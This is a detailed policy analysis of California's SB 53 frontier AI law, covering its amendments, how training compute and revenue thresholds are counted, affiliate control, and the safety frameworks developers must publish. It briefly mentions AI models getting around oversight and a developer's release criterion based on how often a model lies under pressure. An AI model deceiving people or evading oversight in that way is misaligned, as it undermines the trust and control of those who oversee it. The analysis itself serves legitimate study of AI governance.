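The deleted audits, like those in SB 1047, would have reached only companies that accepted they were covered. Another deletion may have mattered as much. The July version of SB 53 applied to all of a developer's foundation models and required its published protocol to list the models it included and explain how it excluded any as harmless. The September version covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and dropped that requirement, so outsiders reading a framework cannot count on learning which models the developer left out, or why.

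The July text would have let the attorney general rewrite the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but only to reach "well-resourced large developers at the frontier" of AI. Covering smaller or less advanced companies would have required a new law. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, defended this power as the flexibility the working group had asked for.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies answered that an attorney general should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who is subject to the law, especially without expertise in AI. They also pointed out that the bill allowed yearly updates but did not require them, and suggested that a legislative committee could review the definition each year instead.

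The September amendments moved the bill most of the way to the opponents' position. The Department of Technology, which normally approves and oversees the state's own computer projects, now advises the legislature each year, and only a new law can change a definition. An attorney general with the power to make rules could also have settled how to count compute or revenue in doubtful cases, as the Air Resources Board did with revenue for the climate laws. SB 53 leaves those questions to the companies until a court or the legislature takes them up.

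The new whistleblower protections had applied to employees generally and to contractors who worked on catastrophic risk, but they now apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The people most likely to notice a misclassification, such as an engineer who tracks chip use or an accountant who adds up revenue, may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law partly offsets this loss because it still protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute.

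The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

The committee's September analysis explains the changes only in general terms, as addressing the opponents' concerns. It also warns that some advocates may not have had time to revise their positions, because the new text had appeared only late the week before. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, in the San Francisco Public Press, reported that Wiener could not recall key details of the last-minute changes when asked that November. It is therefore hard to establish who asked for which deletion. The Senate approved the amended bill by 29 votes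 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Newsom, on signing the bill, said it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive.

### What the Department of Technology must weigh

The act dropped the attorney general's power but kept the criteria for using it almost word for word. Each year the department must recommend any changes it thinks are needed to the definitions of a frontier model and of the two tiers of developer, so that they still describe models and developers at the frontier and, for the top tier, developers with ample resources. The text of the act on AGORA requires the department to consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and to align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's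 purposes. It must also hear from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must weigh how early and how simply a company can tell whether it is covered, and aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

These last considerations follow the working group's three tests, except that the act replaces one of them, whether people agree on how to measure a quantity, with whether the answer is simple to reach. Two careful engineers can apply a simple definition and still get different totals.

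The verifiability criterion is the only part of the act that addresses the possible need to check a developer's own answer. It describes the kind of definition the department should look for, but does not require the department or anyone else to check a particular company.

The criteria also involve trade-offs. Test results are the easiest for outsiders to confirm, but they come too late for a company to plan around. Revenue is easy to confirm when a company publishes audited accounts, but OpenAI and Anthropic, both privately held in 2025, did not publish them. Compute is known early, and outsiders could verify it if data center operators had to report large training runs. The department could recommend that requirement, but only the legislature could impose it.

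## The compute test California enacted in September 2025

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations includes compute from the original training run, any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The act's text on AGORA contains no formula for the total and no list of operations to exclude. Developers have to borrow researchers' methods for estimating compute, and the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on the method.

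### Counting by hardware

One method starts from the machines:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve on the model's arithmetic. They lose the rest waiting for data, for each other or for repairs. Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 35 percent utilization for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

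50,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.36 × 10^26

The model is over the threshold. Before the run, the company knows how many chips it has, how fast they are and roughly how long it has booked them, but it has to predict utilization from earlier runs. With these chips and 90 days, the total reaches 10^26 operations at 25.7 percent utilization, so the law would cover the company at a forecast of 26 percent but not at 25 percent. Monitoring software can also mislead, because it often reports how much of the time a chip is doing anything at all. That figure might be 95 percent on the same run, which would give a total of 3.7 × 10^26.

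A smaller developer may have no such uncertainty. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from a South Korean government program, explains that the team had 512 Nvidia chips for about 70 days, calculated how many operations that allowed, and designed the model to fit that limit. The team could be sure of staying below SB 53's threshold, because reaching it would have required each chip to perform about 3 × 10^16 operations per second, which is more than the chip's top speed.

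A chip's peak rate also depends on the number format, and going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the operations it can perform each second. Cursor, which makes coding software, trained a model in an 8-bit format, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). SB 53 does not mention number length, so a short multiplication counts as much as a long one, and a developer has to use the peak rate for the format it trained in. If the company in the example trained in 8 bits at 25 percent utilization but used its chips' 16-bit rate of 10^15 in the estimate, it would get 9.7 × 10^25 and conclude that it was not covered. The real total would be about 1.9 × 10^26.

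### Counting by parameters

The other common method starts from the model. For a dense transformer, a standard design in which every parameter helps to process every token (a word or piece of a word), the estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a dense model with 500 billion parameters therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 operations for 30 trillion tokens, and 1.05 × 10^26 for 35 trillion.

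The factor of six is based on counting a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations. Chips often perform the pair in one step, and counting it as one operation would halve the total. Researchers and chipmakers conventionally count two, and a court would probably follow them, but SB 53 does not specify which count to use.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the model's parameters. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained such a model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The formula gives 3 × 10^24 operations with the active parameters and 9.3 × 10^25 with all of them. Moonshot then trained the model on about 15 trillion more tokens to make *Kimi K2.5*. The total is now 5.9 × 10^24 operations counting only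 active parameters, far below the threshold, and 1.8 × 10^26 counting all of them, well over it.

The act's threshold is measured in operations, and idle parameters perform none, so the active parameter count is the right one to use. Researchers use it too, for example in *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model. An outsider who started from the headline figure of a trillion parameters would wrongly conclude that Moonshot had passed the threshold.

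*Limite 1B* also describes its total as an estimate rather than a measurement, and the total excludes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 requires developers to count. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that worked, so much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. Cursor used one group of machines to produce them and another to update the model. The act counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes both groups, so a company that counted only the machines updating the model would get too low a total.

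### Later training and planned training

If the company with 50,000 chips had instead run them at 30 percent utilization for 60 days, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. Suppose that some months later it puts the model through reinforcement learning that takes another 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The count is cumulative, so the total is now 1.03 × 10^26 and the company has a frontier model.

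The date on which the law began to apply depends on the company's plans, because the act covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute, even if it has not yet used it. If the company planned the reinforcement learning from the outset, it became a frontier developer on the first day of the 60-day run. If it thought of the extra training only afterwards, it became one when that training began. The total compute is the same in both cases, so only the company's budgets and internal messages would show when it planned the extra training.

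A developer that keeps improving the same model therefore needs a running total. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) described K3.1 Pro, released in October, as a further-trained version of it. All the operations that went into K3 indisputably count toward K3.1 Pro because one company did all the training. After enough such updates, even a small one can take a model over the threshold.

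### Failed runs, teacher models and synthetic data

SB 53 does not define when training starts. A large run usually follows months of small experiments to choose a design. Those experiments train other, smaller models, so the first step of the main run seems the better starting date. A cautious company might choose an earlier one.

The act is less clear about a company that plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and stops at 4 × 10^25. The company became a frontier developer when it began training what it intended to be a frontier model. But the abandoned model never passed 10^26 operations, so it never became a frontier model, and the act has no rule on whether the company then loses its status. A company with one abandoned run and nothing to release would have little to report either way. If its revenue exceeded $500 million, though, it would have to decide whether it still needed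 to publish a framework despite having no frontier model.

A company might also use 4 × 10^25 operations on a run that fails, then start from scratch and succeed with 8 × 10^25. It has used 1.2 × 10^26 in all, but only the successful run trained the model it releases. The act's definition concerns the compute that trained a particular model, so the failed run probably doesn't count. If the company had instead resumed from a saved copy of the failed model, the operations that produced the copy would count. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, also distinguishes the compute for final training runs from a developer's total research compute.

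Distillation is harder to fit into the definition. It means training a student model to imitate a stronger teacher model, usually with far less compute than the teacher took. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teachers for Kimi K3, each for a different kind of task and depth of reasoning, and distilled them into one model. Suppose a developer did the same with a base model that took 6 × 10^25 operations, nine teachers that took 5 × 10^24 each, and a final distillation that took 10^25. The total for the released model would be 7 × 10^25 operations if the teachers are not counted and 1.15 × 10^26 if they are.

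The act's wording leaves open whether a student model's total includes its teachers' compute. A lawyer for the developer would argue that the teachers are separate models. The other side would point out that the act lists what the total "shall include", which leaves room for other things, and that the developer used the teachers' compute to train the student. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggested that the Department of Technology may need to count the teacher's compute, because otherwise a developer could train a large teacher and release only a small student that matches it.

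That loophole is limited, because a developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train the teacher is already a frontier developer, even if it never releases the teacher. It could still release the student without a transparency report. A company that distills somebody else's teacher falls outside the law altogether.

Synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, raises the same question on a smaller scale. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The act has no rule on the compute used to make such data. That compute rarely determines whether a developer crosses the threshold, since a model with 100 billion active parameters needs only about 2 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, a five-hundredth of the threshold. A developer just below the threshold would still have to decide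 whether to count it.

### Building on another company's model

The most consequential gap concerns companies that start from somebody else's model. Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and continue training it. The rule on counting refers to "a preceding foundation model" without specifying whose. The result depends on whether the count includes everyone's training or only the company's own:

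| What the company does | Everyone's training | Its own training only |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 × 10^25 operations to another firm's model that took 6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26: over | 5 × 10^25: under |
| Adds 10^23 to another firm's model that took 1.2 × 10^26 | Just over 1.2 × 10^26: over | 10^23: under |
| Adds 1.1 × 10^26 to another firm's model that took 6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26: over | 1.1 × 10^26: over |

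Curl thinks the statute seems to require the cumulative count, and the statute's inclusion of "the original training run" supports this. The law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), goes slightly further by counting modifications "applied to the model", whoever makes them, while the act counts only those "the developer applies".

The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite reading. It covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and the company in the table's first row used only half that amount. Supporters of the cumulative reading can answer that this definition refers back to the counting rule and therefore includes the original run, but that seems to strain the word "used". A more literal reading has the odd result that the finished model is a frontier model but has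 no frontier developer, because each of the two companies stayed below the threshold.

Curl shows that both readings have awkward consequences. Under the cumulative count, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen, Alibaba's open model, for customer service. Airbnb could not easily check, since Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen. If only a company's own compute counts, businesses such as Cursor and the legal software company Harvey could offer models near the frontier with little oversight. Curl would count all the training compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exclude Airbnb but create a new dispute over what counts as substantial.

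SB 1047 handled the Airbnb problem more clearly. According to the California Assembly's analysis, it covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A company adding 10^23 operations to a large model could have been sure that this rule did not cover the resulting model. The rule would not have applied to the first row of the table, though, because the original model there was too small to be covered.

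In 2026, Cursor built Composer 2 and then Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute to Cursor's own training. If Kimi K2.5's 5.9 × 10^24 operations are the other 15 percent, the whole model took about 3.9 × 10^25, of which Cursor contributed 3.3 × 10^25. Both figures are below the 10^26 threshold, so Cursor did not need to settle whether Moonshot's compute counts toward its total. The estimate omits Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, but the total would reach 10^26 only if Kimi K2.5 took more than two and a half times the compute assumed here.

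Cursor might have had a second defense, that Composer 2 is not a foundation model. The act covers only foundation models, which must be designed for general output, and the company describes Composer 2 as specialized for software engineering. The act has no rule on whether a general model remains general after a company trains it to specialize. The defense would be weak for a coding assistant that still plans, explains and answers questions in ordinary language.

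In May 2026 Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times the total compute. That implies about 4 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold on either reading. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). The act adds up the revenue of companies with a common owner but has no matching rule for compute. If only a company's own compute counts, one subsidiary could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and hand it to another, which could train it with 5 × 10^25 more, and neither would be a frontier developer. A court would probably be unsympathetic if the owner had arranged the work that way to avoid the law.

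### Capable models below the threshold

Critics of the compute threshold cited DeepSeek in 2025, and models released in 2026 are stronger examples. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so its first stage of training would have passed the threshold only if it used about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but K3 may well have stayed below the threshold. In July it ranked fourth of 580 models on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. It scored 57.1, compared with 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 55.7 for its Claude Opus 4.8.

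Composer 2.5, trained with roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, had more mixed results. It solved 79.8 percent of the problems on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a programming test, compared with 80.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 77.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 69.3 percent, below GPT-5.5's 82.7 percent.

Training has become more efficient, which is part of the explanation. Moonshot reported that K3 got about 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as K2. If that holds generally, a result that took 10^26 operations with the older methods now takes about 4 × 10^25. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use more compute when the model answers. In its hypothetical example, a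 capability that would otherwise need 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model reasons longer or makes repeated attempts, a difference that a count of training compute alone could miss.

Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses a slightly slower rate, a doubling every six months, and criticizes fixed thresholds for ignoring this growth. At either rate, a model that barely passes 10^26 is soon well behind the largest. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while missing efficient ones close to it.

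The legislature declared in SB 53's findings that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also accepted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year.

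This is a fair reply about models that trail the frontier, since the legislature chose to deal with them later, but a weaker one about Kimi K3, which was close to the frontier when it was released. Defenders of the threshold can say that the developers with the most compute also gain from efficiency and use the savings for even larger runs, so the best models should stay above 10^26. K3 did trail the best American models in July, but Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index in October. Outsiders cannot tell whether K3.1 Pro's extra training took it over the threshold.

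Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem either. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise that figure to 10^26. If California adopted the 10^25 threshold, Composer 2.5 would exceed it on either reading of the fine-tuning clause, while Kimi K2.5, the model it is built on, would probably still fall below it.

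## The revenue test and the counting of affiliates

A frontier developer faces heavier duties if, "together with its affiliates", it had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York replaced its test based on compute with California's wording in March 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two thresholds identical. The revenue can come from any country, and none of it has to come from AI.

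The best-known developers clearly exceed the $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *As Costs Mount, OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win*, which is 26 times the threshold. Google sells more than $80 billion of advertising a quarter, so it passes the threshold in less than a day. The test is harder to apply to a lab that is growing quickly, has a rich owner or investor, or sells through partners.

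### Which year counts

A lab that earned $300 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 would have only the basic duties throughout 2026, because its tier that year depends on its 2025 revenue. If its sales came in evenly, at $75 million a month, it would pass $500 million in July with no change in status. It would become a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027, when its 2026 revenue starts to count. Neither law gives it a grace period, so it would need a framework ready that day.

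If the same lab's revenue fell to $450 million in 2027, it would return to the lower tier on January 1, 2028, and would no longer have to publish or follow a framework. SB 53 uses a single year's revenue and has no equivalent of the two-year rule that the Air Resources Board's staff proposed for the climate laws.

The revenue figures that AI companies announce are usually no help in applying the revenue test. They tend to be annualized, meaning that the company has projected a recent month or quarter over a full year, and a fast-growing company's annualized figure is far above what it earned. According to 董 (2026), in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Anthropic earned about $4.6 billion in 2025, while its announced annualized figure had passed $9 billion. A small lab whose monthly sales rose in equal steps to $50 million in December could announce $600 million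 in annualized revenue after earning $325 million that year, and an outsider relying on the press release would put it in the wrong tier.

A company whose accounting year does not end in December has to calculate its revenue for the calendar year. Suppose a lab closes its books in June and reports revenue of $520 million for the year to June 2026, including $200 million from the second half of 2025. If it earned $120 million in the first half of 2025, its revenue for calendar 2025 was $320 million. It is therefore in the lower tier throughout 2026, even though it reported more than $500 million in its latest annual accounts.

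The duties of the top tier begin on January 1, but accountants need weeks or months to close and audit the previous year's books, so a lab with revenue near $500 million has to rely on an estimate in the meantime. Neither law requires an audited figure. Private companies generally do not have to publish their accounts, so outsiders have to rely on leaks and press reports. A foreign lab must also choose an exchange rate. Revenue of 3.55 billion yuan is $507 million at 7 yuan to the dollar and $493 million at 7.2.

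### Parents, sister companies and acquisitions

A lab that earns $50 million a year and belongs to a parent earning $5 billion is a large frontier developer, because the test adds their revenues together. Otherwise a rich company could put its AI work in a small subsidiary and face only the lighter duties.

Two companies can also be affiliates because the same individual controls them. If one investor controls both a lab earning $50 million and a supermarket chain earning $2 billion, the lab is in the top tier even if the chain has never given it money.

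Labs inside conglomerates rarely need to trace distant affiliates to reach the $500 million revenue threshold. SpaceX, for example, makes rockets and language models, and according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its supercomputers. At that rate, SpaceX receives $500 million from one customer in about 12 days.

Acquisitions raise a question of timing. Suppose a group that earned $20 billion in 2025 buys a lab that earned $200 million that year, and the sale closes in August 2026, as SpaceX's purchase of Cursor did. If the test counts the 2025 revenue of all the lab's present affiliates, the lab moves to the top tier on the day of the sale. If it counts only companies that were affiliates when they earned the money, the lab's tier doesn't change until January 2027. The first reading seems slightly better, because the definition counts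 what a developer and "its affiliates" earned without requiring that they were affiliated at the time.

The total can also depend on how payments within a group are counted. Suppose a lab earns $300 million, including $100 million from its parent, and the parent earns $250 million from other customers. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $550 million. Consolidated accounts, which leave out payments between the two, would show $450 million. The definition refers to what the companies "collectively had", which fits either method.

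DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm that DeepSeek grew out of. If a DeepSeek model passed the compute threshold, High-Flyer's revenue would count as long as Liang controlled both companies. An investment firm's revenue comes mainly from fees, which rise and fall with the markets. A firm that manages $10 billion and charges 1 percent a year plus a fifth of any gains earns $100 million in a flat year and $600 million in a year when its funds grow by 25 percent. A rise in share prices could therefore move its AI lab into the top tier. If the firm also controls the funds, a court might have to decide whether their trading gains are revenue.

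New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 does not define the word. Under New York's definition, two investors who each hold 30 percent of a lab's votes and agree to vote together might count as one person that controls the lab, and the state could argue that both investors' revenues belong in the total.

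The phrase may also help New York act against an owner that splits one model's training between two subsidiaries to keep each below the compute threshold, because the state could argue that the two are a single person. California's attorney general would have to argue this without the phrase.

### When a minority investor controls a lab

Suppose the lab earning $50 million has no parent, but a technology company with $400 billion in revenue owns 30 percent of it. The lab is in the top tier only if the investor controls it, and neither law defines "control". The revenue counted would be about 800 times the threshold with the investor included and a tenth of the threshold without it.

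California's Corporations Code defines control in two ways, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* (2025). Control generally means the power to direct a corporation's management and policies, directly or indirectly. For three sections, it instead means having more than 50 percent of the votes.

Federal securities law defines an affiliate in nearly the same words as SB 53, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 230.405 Definitions of terms* (2011). The same rule defines control as the power to direct management and policies through votes, by contract or in some other way, and sets no fixed percentage. According to Securities Law Blog's *Rule 144* (2025), lawyers treat 10 percent ownership as a sign of possible control, but the answer depends on the facts. In one case, a court found that a company's largest individual shareholder controlled the company with just over 40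 percent of its shares, including those held by family and a close associate.

Other laws do set percentages for control. California's banking law uses 25 percent of any class of voting shares, according to Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017), and another part of the state's Financial Code uses 35 percent, according to Public.Law's *Financial Code section 31038*. Both also cover an investor below the percentage who directs management by other means, except through an ordinary contract for goods or services. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, recently rewrote its definition, which now protects ordinary shareholder influence below one-third ownership, according to *Influence Without Control* (2026).

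The 30 percent investor would therefore get different answers:

| Definition | Investor has 30% of the votes | Investor has 30% of the shares but no votes |
|---|---|---|
| California corporate law (general) and federal securities law | Depends on its actual power | Unlikely, unless a contract gives it power over management |
| California corporate law (three sections) | No | No |
| California banking law, 25% | Yes | Only if it directs management some other way |
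| California Financial Code, 35% | Only if it directs management some other way | Only if it directs management some other way |
| Delaware corporate law, one-third | Generally no | Generally no |

A court would probably choose the definition in the first row, because SB 53 borrows the securities rule's wording and California's general definition agrees with it. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2026), by J. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, provides some support. It surveys statutes on securities, utilities, banks, insurers and foreign investment, and concludes that all of them test for real power, though some presume control at 20 or 25 percent of the votes. This approach goes back at least to 1912, when the Supreme Court held that the Union Pacific railroad controlled another company with 37.5 percent of its stock, and later 46 percent. The justices also considered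 that Union Pacific's president had become president of the other company.

The statutes Laster studied, however, are meant to hold the people who actually run a company responsible for what it does. The revenue test is meant to identify developers with ample resources, and an investor with $400 billion in revenue can make a lab rich without directing its managers. This is a reason to read "control" broadly, but not a very strong one, because the legislature could have counted the revenue of major investors and did not, and a lab has no claim on its shareholders' income.

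An investor can own a large part of a company without controlling it. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The company's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. A separate trust elects most of the board (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Under a test of actual power, the founders and the trust might both be controllers.

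Anyone arguing that Amazon or Google controls Anthropic would have to rely on contracts. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing it pays for. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces, and its prospectus warned investors about conflicts of interest with those providers. These contracts give the two companies leverage, but a landlord or large supplier can have leverage without running the business. California's banking law excludes ordinary commercial contracts from its definition of control for roughly that reason.

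Anthropic's own revenue is enough to put it in the top tier, but a lab with $50 million in revenue and similar investors could honestly conclude that it belonged in the lower tier.

Federal securities law has a procedure for cases where control is in doubt, which neither AI law includes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 230.410* (2026), a company may disclaim control when there is reasonable doubt about it, but it must state the relevant facts. Under SB 53, a lab with a 30 percent investor can decide in a private memo whether that investor controls it. New York's disclosure statement lists a developer's main owners, but it will not help much in these cases because only labs that already consider themselves large have to file it.

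### Gross and net revenue

In September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. The next month, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The higher figure came from information given to investors, which included the full value of sales through partners so that investors could compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

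When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic uses the gross method, recording $100 of revenue and listing the provider's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI uses the net method and records only its own share. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says the choice depends on whether a company is the principal in the sale or an agent. A principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Both companies follow American accounting rules, and McKenna says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

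The choice between gross and net revenue could change a smaller lab's tier. Suppose a lab sells $200 million directly to customers and $350 million through cloud providers that keep a fifth of the price. Its revenue is $550 million by the gross method and $480 million by the net method. Only the gross figure passes the $500 million threshold, so the lab's accounting method would determine whether it needs a safety framework. OpenAI's revenue would be 1.4 times as high if it counted partner sales in full, and a lab with the same mix of sales could report $360 million by its own method and still pass $500 million by the gross method. Anthropic's revenue would fall by only 6 to 10 percent under the net method, according to a source who spoke to Axios.

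SB 53 and the RAISE Act both refer to "gross revenues", which suggests counting the full price, including the cloud provider's cut, but doesn't settle the question. "Gross" normally means before subtracting expenses, and a lab that uses the net method can reasonably argue that it subtracted nothing, because under the accounting rules the cut was never its revenue. Courts often defer to a company's audited accounts on such points, but a lab near the threshold may not have audited accounts. New York's office could settle the question by rule, but no California agency can.

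Outsiders would struggle to convert one method into the other. According to 董, Bloomberg reported that investors tried to put the two companies' revenues on the same basis and concluded that they lacked enough information. An attorney general examining a private lab from outside would be in much the same position.

### Whether revenue is the right measure

The main argument for a revenue threshold is that it spares small companies, since writing a framework, testing models against it and reporting to the state every quarter all take staff. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post written before the bill passed, concedes that exempting smaller firms could stop the law from protecting established companies against new competitors. A developer can also use figures its finance department already collects to work out its tier before it starts a training run, at least for that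 calendar year.

The newsletter's main objection is that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a small company trains it, so a legislature worried about what these models can do has little reason to exempt some of their developers from its most important duties. The newsletter also argues that thresholds distort competition, because a growing firm has a reason to stay just below one, as French firms do with rules that begin at fifty employees, and a large company can pay a smaller, exempt one to do the regulated work.

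The newsletter also warns that the test could reach thousands of companies with no particular interest in AI, since about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. This objection is weaker, because a bank or hospital chain has no duties under SB 53 unless it also trains a frontier model, and the newsletter predicts that such companies will license models from others. The incentive to stay small is probably weak too, since an AI lab that could triple its sales in a year is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid writing a framework.

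The objection about risk is harder to answer, because a lab can be rich before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without a product on the market. Money from investors isn't revenue. Interest on it might count, but $3 billion at 4 percent earns only $120 million a year. A lab like this could stay in the lower tier for years without having to publish a framework or send the state quarterly summaries of internal risks.

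The exemption is easiest to defend for a start-up that cannot afford the paperwork, but a company that can pay for a training run above 10^26 operations rarely has that problem. A test that also counted money raised or spent on compute would cover rich labs with few customers and still exempt poor ones. SB 53 instructs the Department of Technology to keep the top tier aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers" and does not limit its recommendations to revenue, so the department could recommend such a test.

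## January 2026: the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports take effect

From January 1, 2026, any company that had concluded it was a large frontier developer needed a frontier AI framework on its website. SB 53 requires the company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" this framework. The company does not have to send the framework to the state, and no office approves it.

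### What a framework must cover

The text of the act on AGORA lists ten topics and requires the developer to describe its approach to each. The table groups the topics by function. The examples are invented to show answers specific enough for someone to check.

| Function | What the developer must describe | A checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | How it defines and tests for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | A model crosses the line if it doubles biology students' success at a listed laboratory task |
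| Mitigations | How it responds to the results of those tests | Only customers with verified identities can use such a model |
| Deployment decisions | How it reviews the tests and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company | A named committee approves every release in writing |
| Outside assessors | How it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations | An independent laboratory has three weeks with each new model |
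| Security of model weights | How it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | No employee can copy the weights alone |
| Internal use | How it manages risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | Staff review a weekly sample of what the models did |
| Governance | How it makes sure staff follow these processes, responds to critical safety incidents, and takes in outside standards and best practices | A safety officer reports to the board each quarter |
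| Updates | How it revises the framework, and how it decides that a changed model needs a new transparency report | Any update that raises a dangerous-capability score by a tenth needs a report |

A developer can give much weaker answers and still meet the act's requirements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that developers only had to explain "whether and how" they dealt with catastrophic risk. A framework must address the use of outside assessors, but it would probably be complete if it said the company used none.

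The safety framework of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, shows how much the choice of standard is left to the company (xAI, 2025). Under the framework, dated December 30, 2025, xAI's loss-of-control criterion for releasing a model is that the model lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. SB 53 gives the attorney general no higher standard to enforce, even if a reader thinks this one is low.

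### What "comply with" adds to a promise

Before 2026, a developer that published a safety policy and then ignored it might have broken no law. The California working group noted that an employee who saw the company release a model in breach of its own safety protocol might have had no violation to report. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its framework violates the law, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty. An employee who reports the breach is therefore reporting illegal conduct, so the act's whistleblower protections can apply if the employee works on safety risks.

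How much this adds depends on each framework's wording. xAI's framework commits the company to releasing a system only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, so releasing a model that answered three in 20 would be a breach. Elsewhere the same document lists benchmarks that xAI "may use" for loss-of-control risks and kinds of information it "may publish", and such optional commitments are hard to breach. The act gives every developer some reason to prefer vague wording, since it creates very little legal exposure compared with a precise commitment.

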